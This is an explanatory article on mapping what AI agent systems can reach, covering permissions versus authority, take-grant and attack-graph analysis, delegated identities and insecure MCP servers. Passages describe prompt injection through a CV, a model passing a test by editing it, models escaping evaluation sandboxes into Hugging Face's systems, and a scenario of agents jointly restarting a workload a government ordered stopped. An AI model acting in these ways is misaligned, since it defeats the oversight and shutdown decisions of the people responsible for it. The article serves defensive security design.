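# Mapping what an AI agent system can reach: identities, credentials, tools, runtimes and indirect routes

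## The parts of an agent system

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop and lets it call tools. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' mail and place orders. A company that deploys an agent usually lists what the agent may do, such as read a particular folder, post to a particular channel or change particular files. Each item on the list is a permission, an action that a system's rules allow the agent to take directly.

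A list of the things an agent may touch is a poor guide to what it can bring about, because those things can affect others. Suppose an agent may edit a spreadsheet, and the company's payments program reads its amounts from that spreadsheet. The agent can then change what suppliers get paid, even though payments aren't on its list. Permissions also combine. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, describe an agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending email. Neither tool is malicious alone, but the agent can use them together to send a confidential document out of the company. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat this as a general problem with agents that break a large goal into small steps, because every step can be safe while the sequence is a violation.

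A trust map is a diagram meant to fill the gaps in the list. It shows the parts an agent system can affect or learn from, the connections between them, and the boundary on each connection. A boundary is a mechanism, such as a firewall rule, that blocks an action regardless of what the agent intends. Security engineers have long drawn similar diagrams for ordinary software, and most of the vocabulary also applies to agent systems.

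### What goes on the map

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The model produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. It searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, checks the pantry inventory and orders what is missing. Larger systems contain several agents that hand work to one another, and each needs its own place on the map.

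An identity is the named party (person, service or agent) to which a system attributes a request. If the history of a shared document shows that Maria deleted a paragraph, the identity is Maria's account, even if someone else was at the keyboard. A credential is the secret or signed token that lets its holder act as an identity. A hotel key card is a credential in this sense, since it opens the door for anyone who carries it. A map should keep identities and credentials separate, because an agent that uses Maria's credential appears in the records as Maria.

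A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a weather lookup or a function that sends money. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and using outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that hosts the model opens a separate client for each server, which is a local process or remote service that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts.

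An MCP server and the resource behind it are separate parts of an agent system, and the resource matters more to a map. One server may give access to a folder on the same laptop, and another to a company database or a remote service on the internet. A map that shows only a box marked "tool" leaves the resource out. There are many tools to map. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Acharya and Gupta cite a study by Stein, who monitored 177,436 MCP tools between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that the share that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% over that period.

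The runtime is the container, virtual machine or host, such as a laptop, where the agent's code runs. A sandbox is a runtime deliberately cut off from most of its surroundings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as cloud-hosted virtual machines, closed off from other systems, that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a PowerPoint file. The model usually runs elsewhere, on its provider's machines, so the agent and the sandbox get separate boxes.

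A network path is a route one machine can use to send data to another. A laptop on a home Wi-Fi network normally has a path to the printer. A data store is anything that keeps information after the program that wrote it has finished, such as a family's shared photo folder. Data stores matter on a map because whoever writes to one can influence whoever reads from it later.

The last part is the monitor, a person or program that observes activity and can raise an alarm but does not itself refuse an action. A bank's system acts as a monitor when it texts a customer about an odd purchase after the shop has taken the money, and as a boundary when it declines the card at the till. Many safety plans wrongly count monitors as boundaries.

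### A bug-fixing agent

A company might use an agent to fix bugs in its software. A staff member reports that the invoice page crashes when a customer has no address on file. The agent reads the code, reproduces the crash in a sandbox, installs whatever software packages the tests need, writes a fix and saves it to the company's repository. An automatic process then tests and releases the new code. The agent can also use a web browser, because some bug reports are on websites, and the staff member is already logged in to various accounts in that browser.

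This arrangement is common. Acharya and Gupta report that software development accounts for 67% of all agent tools in Stein's count. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists agents in software development and deployment as one of three use cases that NIST staff propose to study.

The system has 13 parts and 13 connections. Each name in the right-hand column stands for one arrow, and an arrow means "can affect".

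| Part | What it is | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member | The person who asks for fixes | Agent |
| Agent | The language model and the software that runs it | Sandbox; repository token; browser |
| Sandbox | The runtime for the agent's commands, without direct internet access | Package proxy; log store |
| Repository token | A credential that lets its holder change the company's code | Source repository |
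| Source repository | The data store for the code and its history | Build runner |
| Build runner | The machine that tests and releases code when the repository changes | Production |
| Production | The live service that customers use | None |
| Package proxy | An internal server that fetches and caches public software packages for machines without internet access | Public internet |
| Public internet | Everything outside the company's network | None |
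| Browser | A web browser that the agent can operate | Logged-in accounts |
| Logged-in accounts | The staff member's accounts on various websites, including the one for managing the live service | Production |
| Log store | The data store that records activity in the sandbox | Monitor |
| Monitor | A program that reads the logs and can alert someone | None |

The arrow from the agent to the repository token means that the agent can use the token, not that it can alter it. The source repository affects the build runner because the runner executes the code it finds there. The package proxy has an arrow to the public internet because it must send requests out to fetch anything. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, in which sandboxes without internet access could use an internally hosted package service that did have access. The log store affects the monitor because the monitor can react only to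 what the logs contain.

The arrows in the table describe effects, which can exist without anyone having granted a permission. The log store can influence the monitor, for example, though nobody gave it permission to. Siu and colleagues build a similar graph of users, files, tools and databases, but its edges represent permission to access or influence another party, so user A has an edge to A's own calendar and none to B's. An agent's reach is everything it can affect or learn, directly or through other parts. We find it by following the arrows in the table one after another.

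The table's arrows all run outward, from the person giving instructions towards the world, so they leave out the text that travels back. The agent reads code from the repository, pages in the browser and error messages from the sandbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses two graphs to cover both directions. One records authority, meaning who can act on whose behalf, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A tool belongs in both, because the agent needs authorization to use it and nobody has vetted the text it returns. The paper proposes consulting both graphs at each tool call, to check whether the agent has authority for the action and whether the text that prompted the action should have been allowed to prompt it. On the bug-fixing map, the return flows would be a second set of lines over the same 13 parts.

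*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) describes other weaknesses of plain arrows in diagrams of high-risk automated systems in general. A plain arrow cannot show that an action needs two things at once, so the paper uses arrows with several starting points. If the company required a colleague's approval for every release, for example, the arrow into production would have to start from both the code and the approval. Separate boxes can also make parts look independent when they are not. If one administrator's password controls both the log store and the build runner, a thief who has it controls both. Diagrams of normal work also tend to omit the power to change how the work is done, such as the ability to edit the build runner's settings. Simple arrows with notes beside them are enough for a first map, as long as whoever draws it remembers these limits.

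### How an agent differs from ordinary software

With an ordinary program, the mapmaker can read the code. An invoicing program may hold a password for the entire customer database, but if it contains only two queries then it will run those two queries tomorrow as well, barring a bug or a break-in. An agent has no such script. Siu and colleagues write its behaviour as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

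At step $t$, the model $f$ samples an action $a_t$ given the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory $M_t$. Because the agent chooses each step as it runs, the same request can lead to different steps in different runs.

This makes the principle of least privilege hard to apply. Engineers who follow it give each identity only the permissions its job requires, so they have to know what the job requires. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their paper is a request for comments and does not answer the question. In the meantime, a map has to include connections that the agent could use, even if no task so far has called for them.

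Text that the agent reads can also redirect it, which is called prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The attacker doesn't need access to the system and can simply leave text where the system will process it. A stranger could attack the bug-fixing agent by filing a bug report. A database engine can keep commands apart from data, but a language model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from material to work on. David C therefore doubts that developers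 will ever fully remove the weakness, and advises them to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Models have since become much more resistant to such attacks. In August 2026 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every such evaluation it includes. But David C's advice still holds, because an attacker who can plant text on public pages can try far more than 15 times.

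An agent can do damage without any attacker being involved. The risks that NIST considers new to agents include harm from uncompromised models, for instance through specification gaming, where a model satisfies the wording of a task in a way its designers did not want. The bug-fixing agent might make a failing test pass by editing the test. OpenAI writes that most such behaviour consists of simple shortcuts, like finding the answer on a public website or in a code project's version history. But some routes are much longer. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's own models got out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This affects how to map a connection such as the package proxy, which exists to fetch packages. With ordinary software, it might be reasonable to label its arrow "package downloads". With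 an agent in the sandbox, the arrow has to stand for every request the proxy can send, except those that some boundary blocks.

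## Permission and reach

Access control researchers have standard terms for describing the gap between an agent's permissions and its reach. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) uses "permission" for a program's right to act directly on something and "authority" for its ability to cause effects, directly or through others. An agent's reach is its authority plus whatever it can learn.

In Miller's example, a user named Alice has permission to write to the file that lists a computer's accounts. Another user, Bob, doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks for. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, although nobody has broken a rule and a list of his permissions wouldn't show this. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions and partly from how Alice behaves.

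Behaviour is easy to overlook because it can change while every permission stays the same. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) proposed to an access-control mailing list that one new word cover both permission and authority. Alan Karp, another member, replied with an example about a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but the server shows the file to every visitor, so every visitor has the authority to read it. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a good place for secrets.

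Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show that the way a program receives its instructions can change how much authority it needs. They compare two commands for copying a file on a Unix system. The `cp` command receives two file names as text, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program. `cat` needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all of the user's authority.

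### The clerk who always approves

The bug-fixing agent has no permission to buy anything. Suppose, though, that it can file purchase requests and a finance clerk approves every one. By Miller's definition, the agent has the authority to spend the company's money, because the clerk behaves as Alice did. If a stricter clerk takes over and rejects any supplier that isn't on an approved list, the agent's authority shrinks to purchases from approved suppliers. Its permission stays the same, and so does the drawing, which still runs from agent to clerk to payments.

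Miller compares several things an analyst could compute in a case like this.

| What to compute | Inputs | Difficulty | Can it miss an indirect route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Today's direct access | Trivial | Yes |
| Actual authority over time | Permissions and the behaviour of every part | Intractable | No |
| Upper bound from the arrangement alone | Permissions, on the assumption that every part passes on all it can | Easy | No, but it gives many false alarms |
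| Upper bound with some behaviour | Permissions and the known behaviour of a few parts | Harder, but feasible | No, and it gives fewer false alarms |

The arrangement of arrows on a trust map is enough to give an upper bound on what an agent can affect. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent to the payments system, the agent can't affect payments, provided the map is complete. A chain shows only that it might. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later turned these informal ideas into formal definitions for a small programming language.

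Treating every clerk as a pass-through would make the map useless, because almost anyone can be talked into something. An agent that can email the staff would then reach everything the staff can do, and the map would show everything reaching everything. The sensible compromise is to count a refusal as a boundary only where something fixed enforces it, such as a payment program that rejects any supplier outside the list, however the request is worded. If a human clerk usually spots odd requests, the arrow should stay, with a note beside it. If the clerk could refuse but never has, the arrow should stay without a note.

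### The take-grant model

In practice, permissions move between people and programs, because people share passwords and programs pass tokens to other programs. The take-grant model, which Snyder (1980) sets out in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes this movement with a graph and four fixed rules. Each node in the graph is either a subject, such as a person or running program, which can act, or an object, such as a file, which can't. Each arrow lists the rights that one node has over another. These can include ordinary rights, such as reading and writing, and two special rights, "take" and "grant". In every rule, $x$ is a subject.

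| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | $x$ may take from $y$, and $y$ holds a right over $z$ | $x$ gains that right over $z$ |
| Grant | $x$ may grant to $y$, and $x$ holds a right over $z$ | $y$ gains that right over $z$ |
| Create | None | $x$ makes a new part and holds any rights it likes over it |
| Remove | $x$ holds rights over $y$ | $x$ gives up some or all of them |

The simplest derivation has three nodes. An agent may take from a password vault, and the vault holds the right to write to a database. Applying the take rule once gives the agent that right too.

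Snyder works through a less obvious case. Subject $a$ may grant to subject $c$, and $c$ may grant to $b$. It looks as though rights can only flow away from $a$. But $a$ can still acquire $c$'s right over $b$, in four steps:

1. $a$ creates a new object $d$, with take and grant rights over it.
2. $a$ grants $c$ the right to grant to $d$.
3. $c$ grants $d$ its own right over $b$.
4. $a$ takes that right from $d$.

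The new object works like a shared folder in which $c$ leaves something for $a$ to pick up. The right has moved from $c$ to $a$, against the direction of the arrow. The same steps would work for any right $c$ held.

This is why the model's main question, whether one part can ever obtain a given right over another, can be answered quickly. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) covers graphs that contain only subjects. In such a graph, $p$ can obtain a right over $q$ exactly when some $s$ already holds that right over $q$ and a chain of take or grant arrows links $p$ to $s$, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can check for a chain by visiting each part and each arrow once, without trying the endless sequences of new parts that the create rule allows, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. If the graph also contains objects,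 which can't act, a chain that passes through them works only with certain patterns of arrows, but the test still takes linear time.

The analysis so far assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also asks when $p$ can steal a right, meaning that $p$ gets it without anyone who held it at the start granting it away. If $p$ is a subject, it must be able to obtain a take right over one of those holders. The agent with the password vault meets this condition. In the four-step case $a$ does not, because nobody has a take right over $c$, so $a$ needs $c$'s help. Snyder calls the smallest number of subjects who must act the "conspiracy", which is one for the vault and two for the four-step case. This number is useful on a trust map because it separates the routes an agent can take alone from those that need help from somebody like the obliging clerk.

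Information can move even when rights don't. In 1979 Matt Bishop and Snyder added four rules for this, which Miller credits as the first analysis to look beyond permissions. In each rule, $x$ ends up learning what $z$ knows:

- **Post:** $z$ writes to $y$, and $x$ reads $y$.
- **Pass:** $y$ reads $z$ and writes to $x$.
- **Spy:** $x$ reads $y$, and $y$ reads $z$.
- **Find:** $z$ writes to $y$, and $y$ writes to $x$.

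The log store in the bug-fixing map is an example of the "post" rule, because the sandbox writes to it and the monitor reads from it. A stranger who hides instructions in a bug report uses the same rule in the other direction, since the agent reads what the stranger wrote. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's distinction between transferring rights and transferring information.

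*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, extended the take-grant model and used the extended version to find security weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out fixes.

### What undecidability means for a map

The take-grant rules are tractable because they are fixed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had asked the same question about protection rules in general in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. A system's designer may write any commands that check cells, change them, and add or delete rows and columns. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such set of commands, whether a subject could ever acquire a particular right. Their proof uses commands that make the table imitate a general-purpose computer,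 so that a subject acquires the right exactly when the imitated program halts. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Harrison and colleagues also found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected a faulty proof about one of these cases, in which each command performs a single operation. The general result stands, but Miller complains that people often misread it as applying to every protection system. It shows only that designers can write rules that defeat analysis, which Miller calls "depressingly easy". Miller counts at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the question is decidable.

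A map with a fixed list of parts is finite, so a computer can always work out what the agent reaches on it. This is no longer guaranteed if the agent can create new accounts, tokens or further agents without limit, under rules of any complexity. Even then, the mapmaker can treat everything the agent creates as part of the agent. This gives some false alarms, but the calculation still ends, and if it finds that the agent can't reach something, that result is reliable. The theorem does rule out a product that gives an exact yes or no for every permission system a vendor might invent.

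### Attack graphs

Network defenders use a related drawing called an attack graph, which shows how an intruder could combine small steps to get to something valuable. Defenders can use it to show both steps that need several conditions at once (AND), which plain arrows can't express, and goals with several alternative routes (OR). If releases on the bug-fixing map needed a colleague's approval, the two ways to change the live service would look like this as logical rules:

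$$\text{production} \leftarrow \text{build runner} \wedge \text{approval}$$

$$\text{production} \leftarrow \text{logged-in accounts}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the release rule applies only when the agent meets both conditions. Two rules with the same conclusion express "or".

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) describes MulVAL, a long-established program for building attack graphs. MulVAL takes facts about machines, settings and known flaws, plus rules in a logic language called Datalog, and derives everything that follows from them. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and users can trace each conclusion back to the facts behind it.

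Stevanovic and Wachter gave MulVAL facts from security scanners and rules written with a language model's help. On 54 web-security exercises, MulVAL always found at least one path to the goal, and its reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds. But on average the paths covered only 53.7% of the types of flaw in the exercises, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those flaws. Logical derivation is fast and reliable, so the quality of an attack graph depends mostly on the facts and rules it is built from.

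The best-known use of attack graphs is on company directories. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, records each user, computer and group. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, traces this use of attack graphs back to Heat-ray, a 2009 project by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon. Heat-ray addressed the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder uses one account to get into a machine, finds another account's credentials there, and repeats the process with that account. For example, an administrator who logs in to an ordinary office computer can leave credentials in its memory. Whoever controls that computer may then be able to act as the administrator, though no one has granted them that permission.

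A tool called BloodHound now draws these graphs automatically, with arrows for relationships such as group membership, administrator rights and active logins. Ngo cites a finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had a path to the most critical accounts and machines. These companies have professional administrators and written permission policies, so the figure is good evidence that lists of permissions leave out much of what users can reach. Ngo also warns that a graph drawn once goes out of date, since people log in and out all day and administrators keep granting new rights.

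### Calculating the agent's reach

The method for finding an agent's reach is short. Start with the agent, add every part that the rules now allow, and repeat until nothing changes. If $R_k$ is the set of parts after round $k$, and $R_0$ contains only the agent, then

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\,y : \text{some rule gives } y \text{ and all its conditions are in } R_k\,\}$$

On a map with plain arrows, each rule requires only that the part at the arrow's tail is already in the set. The procedure must end because every round except the last adds at least one part, and the map has only 13. Parts never leave the set, so if someone revokes a credential halfway through, the method may overstate what the system can reach, which is safer than understating it.

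On the bug-fixing map, without the approval rule, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | New parts | Total reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbox; repository token; browser | 3 |
| 2 | Package proxy; log store; source repository; logged-in accounts | 7 |
| 3 | Public internet; monitor; build runner; production | 11 |
| 4 | None | 11 |

The agent has 3 direct connections and reaches 11 parts. The only other part, the staff member, is not counted because the arrows leave out return flows such as the agent's reports.

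Production enters the set in round 3, through the browser and the logged-in accounts. A longer route runs through the repository token, the source repository and the build runner. A security team might first think to block the arrow from the build runner to production, since the build runner releases code, but the agent would still reach 11 parts. Production would be among them because the browser route stays open. If the team instead blocks only the arrow from the logged-in accounts to production, the agent still reaches production, one round later. The two routes share no arrows, so no single cut can close both. Blocking both arrows into production removes it from the set and reduces the total to 10.

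Computer scientists call the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates two parts a minimum cut, and fast algorithms can find one. There may be several. Removing the agent's repository token and its browser also takes two cuts, and leaves only 5 parts within reach: the sandbox, package proxy, public internet, log store and monitor. But the agent could no longer save its fixes. Ngo describes the same problem on company networks, where some arrows have to stay because people need them for their work. If a program must ask an administrator which arrows can go, finding the strategy with the fewest expected questions is computationally intractable. Deciding which arrows to remove is therefore much harder than working out what an agent can reach.

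Requiring approval for releases would close the build runner's route only if the agent can't obtain that approval. If colleagues approve releases by clicking a button on a website, and the staff member's logged-in account also has permission to approve them, the agent gets the approval in the same round as it gets the build runner, and meets both conditions in the next round.

### Several agents, and several kinds of power

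The same calculation works for a group of agents, as long as it starts with everything that any of them holds. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, show how much a separate review of each agent can miss. They imagine a government that has ordered an AI workload to stop, and five agents that help run the data centres by handling planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity and continuity of service.

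No agent can restart the workload alone from the normal starting state. Of the 31 possible groups, counting single agents, 10 can restart it. The smallest is a pair: the scheduler classifies the workload as critical and makes a standby copy that the stop order doesn't cover, and the continuity agent starts the copy. The other basic route takes three agents. The planner marks the workload as critical, the cyber-defence agent flags the official behind the order as suspicious, which voids the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original. Each of these actions is within the rules. Both routes need the continuity agent, so restricting that agent would close them. On the bug-fixing map, blocking access to production takes two cuts.

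Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand and ran no experiment, so it shows what the permissions in one invented system allow but not how often real agents would do it. They also found that the continuity agent can restart the workload with no help if an earlier episode has left the workload marked as critical and the official flagged. The starting set for a map of a real system should therefore include whatever earlier runs have left behind.

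A single graph also blurs the difference between sending a message, authorizing an action and carrying it out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these powers in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*. They use the example of a $100 expense claim that has not really been approved. One agent may pass along a message about the approval without any right to sign it. Another may ask the payment tool to pay, and the tool may refuse unless two of three designated parties have signed. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one graph for messages and another for who can request which action. Between them sits a list of the groups whose signatures are enough. They define the "authority cut" of an action $x$ as the size of the smallest such group:

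$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the collection of groups that can authorize $x$. The cut is two for the expense claim, so an attacker who controls one signer can't produce a valid approval for a false claim. This holds only if the signers' credentials are independent and don't rely on a shared password.

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on 48 tasks in which the claim was false and the proof of approval was invalid. The models differed greatly in how often they still requested the forbidden action.

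| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected because the tool was built to reject invalid proofs. The table is still good evidence for boundaries, since without the tool's check, the system's safety would depend entirely on which model it used.

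A valid signature doesn't make a claim true, so the check can still let a false action through. In a separate test on 80 tasks, the false action always went through when the attacker controlled enough signers to meet the authority cut, and never when the attacker controlled fewer. Llama was the only model in the final version of this test, and the researchers had selected it partly for its behaviour in a pilot, so the result mainly confirms that the mechanism works as designed.

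The experiments on messages also suggest marking on a map which parts of a system can rewrite a message and which can only pass it on. When the final message stayed the same, sending it by a different route made little difference. None of 27 comparisons met the researchers' threshold for a large effect, a change of at least 10 percentage points that chance was unlikely to explain. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route sometimes mattered a lot. In one setting, a change of route lowered the rate of false actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, raised it by 6.7 for Llama and left Nemotron's unchanged. These numbers shouldn't be applied to real systems, because the routes differed in several respects at once, the tasks were artificial, and none of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026.

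Even three structures leave out the purpose of an action. Siu and colleagues argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. The same instruction to delete a file, word for word, could come from the file's owner during a clean-up or from a web page that an attacker controls. In their formal model, a judgement about an action depends on the permission graph and five other things: the user's request, the history of the task, the agent's memory, the state of the outside world, and the list of parties who have proved their identity. On the bug-fixing map, the arrow from the repository token to the source repository looks the same whether the agent is saving the fix that the staff member wanted or a change that a stranger slipped into a bug report.

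## Identities and credentials

The bug-fixing map shows the repository token but not whose it is. If the staff member, Maria, asks the agent to fix the invoice page and the agent saves a change to the code, anyone who later investigates that change will want to know who asked for it, whose authority allowed it and which program made it. When Maria edits a file herself, the answer to the first two questions is Maria and the program rarely matters, but when an agent makes the change, all three answers can differ.

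### Own, borrowed and shared identities

A company can give the agent its own account, let it use a person's identity, or give it the password to a service account. Service accounts are meant for programs, and several other programs may already use the same one.

An agent can borrow an identity by impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent presents Maria's own credential, and the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from Maria. An agent working in her logged-in browser impersonates her. In delegation, the agent presents a token that names both of them, with Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, drew this distinction in its 2020 standard for token exchange. The standard puts the actor in a field called `act`. Auth0, a company that sells login systems,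 uses the field for agents and can nest a second `act` inside it to show which application the request came from.

The table shows what the records of the receiving service would typically contain after Maria's request.

| Arrangement | Who asked | Whose authority | Which program acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity | Missing | The agent's | The agent |
| Delegation | Maria | Maria's, within the agent's limits | The agent |
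| Impersonation | Maria, even if it was someone else | Maria's | Missing |
| Shared service account | Missing | The account's | Missing |

The arrangement also changes which arrows belong on the map. An agent with its own identity has the same arrows whoever is using it. An agent that impersonates Maria gets all of her arrows, including those unrelated to bugs. An agent that uses a shared service account gets all the permissions the account has been given for other programs, and its reach can grow when someone gives one of those programs a new job.

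Delegation can keep the agent's reach smaller. In Microsoft's system, according to the security company Red Canary, an agent acting for a user gets only the overlap between the agent's permissions and the user's. If $P_a$ is the set of things the agent may do and $P_u$ the set that user $u$ may do, the agent can do $P_a \cap P_u$ for that user. But a map has to cover everyone who might use the agent, so the upper bound is

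$$\bigcup_u \,(P_a \cap P_u)$$

If the whole company can use it, this may be nearly all of $P_a$.

Even a delegated token shows only that Maria let the agent act for her. If a stranger's bug report led the agent to make a change, the record will still name only Maria and the agent.

Activity logs can also omit identity details that a token contains. When an agent acts for a person, tokens from Entra, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, carry the person's ID in one field and the agent's in another, plus a code that marks the actor as an agent. Some services accept only user accounts, so a company can also give an agent a user account, which the token marks with another code. But the activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs access Microsoft's email, files and directories, list agents as ordinary applications and agents' user accounts as ordinary users.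 Microsoft therefore tells investigators to match the entries against the sign-in logs. Agents' sign-ins can be spread over four types of log.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when a program has authority from two sources. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let users of its compiler name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics and where the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

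Nobody stole a credential, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler had some authority from its user and some of its own, but it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. The `cat` command gets its files in much the same way. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

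An agent that serves two users can become a confused deputy too. Suppose Maria works in payroll and Tom in sales, and the agent has one account that can read both departments' folders. Tom asks for a summary of the pay review. The file server checks the agent's account, which has access to payroll files, and returns the document. The agent might refuse Tom, but that depends on its behaviour and so isn't a boundary. If the agent had to present a token delegated by Tom, the server would reject the request. Even then, if the agent remembers what it read for Maria, Tom can ask about it without any request going to the file server. The map therefore needs an arrow from the payroll folder to Tom unless each user's sessions have separate memory.

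MCP servers are also deputies, because they usually hold the credentials for the resources behind them. A database behind such a server receives only the server's identity. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied servers that obtain authorization during one caller's session and then use it for anyone else who connects. They call this caller identity confusion and attribute it to how developers write servers, since the MCP specification allows an authorization to be reused but doesn't define which callers it should cover.

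Huang and colleagues wrote a program to look for the problem in the code of 6,137 MCP servers. The program finds where a tool request starts to run, traces the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as reading a file or running a command, and looks for an authorization check along each path. If a check exists but the code doesn't show whether it applies to every request, the program starts the server and sends test requests.

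They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Some servers have more than one of these weaknesses:

| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks while running, but partial or based on shared memory | 1,639 |

Many of the servers never request authorization, so they have none to reuse. Even among the 66 classified servers with over 1,000 GitHub stars, about 65% were insecure.

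The overall share is approximate. The breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, and without those the insecure share would be 52.7%. On a sample of 100 projects, the program found only 90–92% of authorization checks, so it may have classed some sound servers as insecure. The study also examined code rather than live installations. A server on one person's laptop that accepts connections only from that person's agent has a single caller, so it can't confuse one caller with another. If another agent can connect, the map needs an arrow from that agent to the server, and through it to everything the server's credentials open. Huang and colleagues recommend that a server open a separate session for each caller and check every request against it.

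### What a credential allows

Five properties of a credential determine how much it adds to a map. The last column gives plausible values for the repository token.

| Property | Question | Repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which actions does it allow? | Changing code in one repository |
| Audience | Which service accepts it? | The company's code-hosting service |
| Lifetime | When does it stop working? | After eight hours |
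| Use by a thief | Does a copy work for anyone? | Yes |
| Issuers | Who can create more? | The repository's administrators |

Even a narrow scope can lead to more access. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, that an agent with permission to read email can extract password-reset links.

A short token lifetime helps only if the holder can't easily get another token. A sample agent token in Microsoft's documentation lasts eight hours and five minutes. But the agent's software gets such tokens by presenting a longer-lived credential, such as a certificate, which Microsoft recommends replacing at least once a year. Someone who steals the certificate may be able to keep getting new tokens for months.

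Most tokens work for anyone who copies them. Some systems also require the sender to prove possession of a private key, using a method the IETF calls "Demonstrating Proof of Possession". A copied token is useless without the key, but an agent can still misuse a token in the runtime where the key is available.

Credential issuers are easy to miss because they may never use the credentials they issue. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a Microsoft role meant only for managing agents. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, the role also let its holder take over the identities of unrelated programs.

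An agent can come to hold a credential in four ways, and the map needs a connection for each:

| How the agent gets it | Example | Arrow to add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it to the agent | The repository token | Agent to token |
| It is already in the runtime | A database password in the sandbox's settings | Sandbox to password |
| A cloud metadata service issues it | A token for the virtual machine's own identity | Sandbox to metadata service, then to token |
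| The agent finds it in data | A key that a customer pasted into a bug report | Browser to key |

Each credential then needs an arrow to whatever it opens. Build runners' tokens and browsers' session cookies belong in this table too.

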